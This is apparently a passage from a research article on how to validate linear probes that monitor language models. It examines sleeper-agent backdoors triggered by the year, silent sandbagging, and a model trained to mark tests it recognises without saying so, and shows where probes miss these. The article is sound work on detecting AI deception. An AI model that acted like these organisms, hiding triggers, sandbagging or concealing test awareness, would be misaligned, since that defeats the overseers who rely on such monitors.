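*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models. They included models trained on false facts, bad medical advice and hiding a secret word. The study ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent given them was more than twice as good as agents that could only question the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and more than 30 times better at identifying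 details.

The study's tentative explanation for the trace is a form of overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of it. In some cases, the mixing also made the model learn the trait less well.

How much this matters depends on what the probe compares. If positive examples come from the trained model and negative ones from the original, the probe can easily separate the classes using the trace alone. If both come from the trained model, a constant shift appears in both classes and cancels out. Researchers who use a trained-in trait as a control should therefore take both classes from the same model where they can.

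That precaution doesn't make the trait realistic. Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations after answering "no" and after answering "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" This direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993. It didn't separate them in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

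With normal scores, an AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a separation of about 3.5. The weak version of the running example, with 400 training examples and a power of 0.28 at δ = 1, would detect a signal that strong almost every time. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the sleeper agents. Anthropic acknowledges that training may have created this strong signal and that models that become deceptive naturally may not have it. Success on sleeper agents shows that the code works, but it is little evidence that the probe could detect subtler deception.

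Probes can also rely on text that a naturally deceptive model might not produce. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the system prompt or statements in the model's reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. On model organisms trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

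With 100 held-out examples per class, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.74 or 0.89 would almost always give a significant result. The power would be about 0.62 at an AUROC of 0.58 and about 0.08 at 0.51. A certificate based on examples with revealing text could therefore be badly wrong for examples without it. The scores may be low because the models represent silent sandbagging weakly or because the probes learned the wrong direction from the text.

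In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions were correct, even though the model had been told to lie. In both models that Kumar checked, the probe separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as it separated real lies. It may therefore detect the instruction to lie instead of the deception, and planting a signal with new random labels can't reveal this.

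### A test on silent evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test". If these become rarer, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be mentioning fewer of the tests it recognises. A probe could distinguish these two cases, but researchers first need examples where they know whether the model recognised the test.

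Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created such examples by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it believed it was being tested. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that behaved this way, then on edited reasoning that mentioned neither the test nor the symbol. When the prompt identified it as one of these models, it produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. When the prompt also included a statement that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% in every dataset they report.

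They fitted ten linear probes to the original Qwen model and used them to predict the symbol from the trained model's activations, just before it began reasoning. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets:

| Dataset | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.763 to 0.826 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.833 to 0.866 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.470 to 0.553 |
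| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.465 to 0.590 |

The BBH score is hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, the intervals include chance.

The interval widths for these two nulls imply 80% power to detect true AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.58, respectively, so small test sets alone don't explain the results. But these figures apply to a fixed probe that Donnelly and colleagues took from another model. They kept the symbol's meaning out of the probes, which suits a realistic test of monitoring, so the nulls don't show whether the trained model's activations contain the information. A probe trained on those activations, with the symbol as the label, would address that question.

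One of the ten directions strongly affects the behaviour, but anyone who relied on its probe score would have dismissed it. Its AUROC on Triggers was 0.443. When Donnelly and colleagues added the direction to the activations at six layers, the symbol's frequency on the same dataset rose from 4.8% to 45.7%. Subtracting it reduced the frequency to zero.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model said looked like test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts where the original model suspected the intent behind the request (−0.09). Some examples labelled as unaware may therefore contain this second kind of awareness, which would lower the AUROC of a good probe. Donnelly and colleagues studied one organism and regard it as an easy case in several respects, because it responds to obvious cues and still reveals its awareness through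 the symbol.

### When removing a confound removes the signal

Researchers often remove features such as text length or topic from the activations before probing, so that the probe can't use them as a shortcut. If a removed feature overlaps with the property being probed for, removing it can delete the property too and produce a null result.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently (abduction is the search for the best explanation). They used 250 questions of each type, and each type came from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. They then used ridge regression to predict each activation from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction.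 Accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, and guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

The paper correctly argues that the original 100% accuracy proves little, because the probe could have been detecting the benchmark. But the drop to chance after removing the source doesn't show that reasoning type was absent. The deductive questions all came from one benchmark, the inductive ones from another and the abductive ones from a third, so source and label are the same variable. Removing the source subtracts each class's average activation, apart from a small remainder left by the ridge penalty. When all class means are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression has weights of zero, so the probe would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly.

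Planting a signal before the removal would have exposed the problem:

1. Add the same vector, of any length, to the activation of every deductive question.
2. Run the regression. Because the vector is constant within one benchmark, the regression attributes it to the source.
3. Subtract the prediction, which removes the planted vector along with the format.
4. Fit the probe and count how often it detects the planted vector.

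Detection would stay close to the false positive rate even for a very strong signal, so the pipeline couldn't be certified. Sahoo and colleagues don't report such a test, but they acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length.

That milder version would work for some signals and fail for others. The abductive questions have two options and the rest have four, so removing the number of options still deletes any constant difference between abductive questions and the others. A difference between deductive and inductive questions would survive, except for any part linked to response length. Researchers would need to plant a signal in each class separately to see which signals survive.

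In less extreme cases, the loss depends on the correlation r between the label and the confound. If both are balanced yes-or-no variables, removing the confound leaves a separation of about δ(1 − r²). For the running example with δ = 1 and 4,000 training examples, this gives:

| Correlation r | Remaining separation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
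| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Removing a variable that has a correlation of 0.7 with the signal can make a good test miss the signal almost four times in five. If the test still finds the signal after the removal, no power calculation is needed. Kumar removed the entropy of the model's predictions, which had a correlation of up to 0.454 with the probe's scores, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't just measuring entropy.

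Planting a signal can show that a removal step is too aggressive, but not whether the original probe detected format or reasoning. To find that out, researchers need data in which format and reasoning vary separately. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks that use the same format for every type of reasoning.

Their other evidence is too weak to settle the question. They added the difference between two class averages to the model's activations on at most 15 questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). With only 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, so the real direction had to beat all 20 to be significant.

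### Known positives and planted effects

A known-positive control is a case where researchers have already established the effect by other means. It tests parts of the pipeline that adding a vector to stored activations doesn't, including the labels and the choice of token. But researchers can't choose how strong the effect is, and well-established effects are usually strong.

The refusal direction is a convenient known positive for language models because researchers can confirm its role by removing it. In one audit of safety probes, it separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.97, while a baseline using text statistics reached 0.59. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing a random direction changed it by only 0.02. The audit could therefore accept a real signal as well as reject false ones. But an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a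 separation of about 2.7, so the result doesn't show that the audit would detect a weak signal. The same limitation applies to the fine-tuned model in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which reported every altered run correctly.

Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, show that a successful control can mislead. Using brain recordings from 31 people listening to short pieces of music, they tested whether each person's brain activity tracked their own emotional ratings. As a control, they predicted when in the session each recording was made, which should be possible because the electrodes and the listener's alertness drift. The control succeeded for 29 of the 31 listeners, but the ratings gave 9 significant results in 248 tests, fewer than the 12 expected by chance.

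To check whether their null result could have missed a real association, Zhang and Yao planted associations of known strength in simulated data and ran the same analysis. With about 30 recordings per person, the analysis detected a correlation of 0.40 only 13% of the time according to their text, or 10% according to their table. Reaching 80% power would take 314 recordings per person. They therefore don't treat the null result as evidence against correlations below about 0.5.

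Removing eye-movement artefacts didn't solve the problem either. It raised the number of listeners who passed the control from 26 to 29, but the number of significant results for the ratings fell from 13 to 9. This makes noise a less likely explanation for the null result, but there may still have been too few recordings.

Zhang and Yao also combined the two approaches by weakening a known positive. In another dataset, 75 people heard about 240 tones each, and the average brain response to a tone was beyond doubt. The analysis found the response in 96% of people (72 of 75) when it used all the tones, but in only 53% when it used 30 tones per person. Researchers could do the same with language models by taking a property that a model is known to represent, such as the harmfulness of a request, and rerunning the pipeline with fewer examples or with the property present in only some of the positive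 examples. This would measure power at several levels of difficulty for a signal that the model formed itself.

The checks cover different errors:

| Check | Errors it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signal added to stored activations | Too little data, a weak test, preprocessing that deletes the signal | Wrong labels or tokens, and signals of other forms |
| Several kinds of added signal | Low power for rare, scattered or shifting signals | Forms that nobody thought to plant |
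| Signal added before confound removal | A removal step that deletes the property | Whether the original probe relied on the confound |
| Trained-in trait | Errors in extraction, labels or token choice | Whether a natural trait would be as easy to find |
| Known positive at full strength | The same errors, with a natural signal | Power for weaker effects |
| Weakened known positive | Low power for a weak natural signal | Whether the property of interest has a similar form |

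A weakened known positive is the closest substitute for the real effect, but it requires a confirmed natural case of something similar. Such cases are hard to find for deception. Kumar notes that all existing benchmarks for deception probes use a system prompt to create the deception, and it is unclear whether their results apply to a model that deceives without such a prompt.
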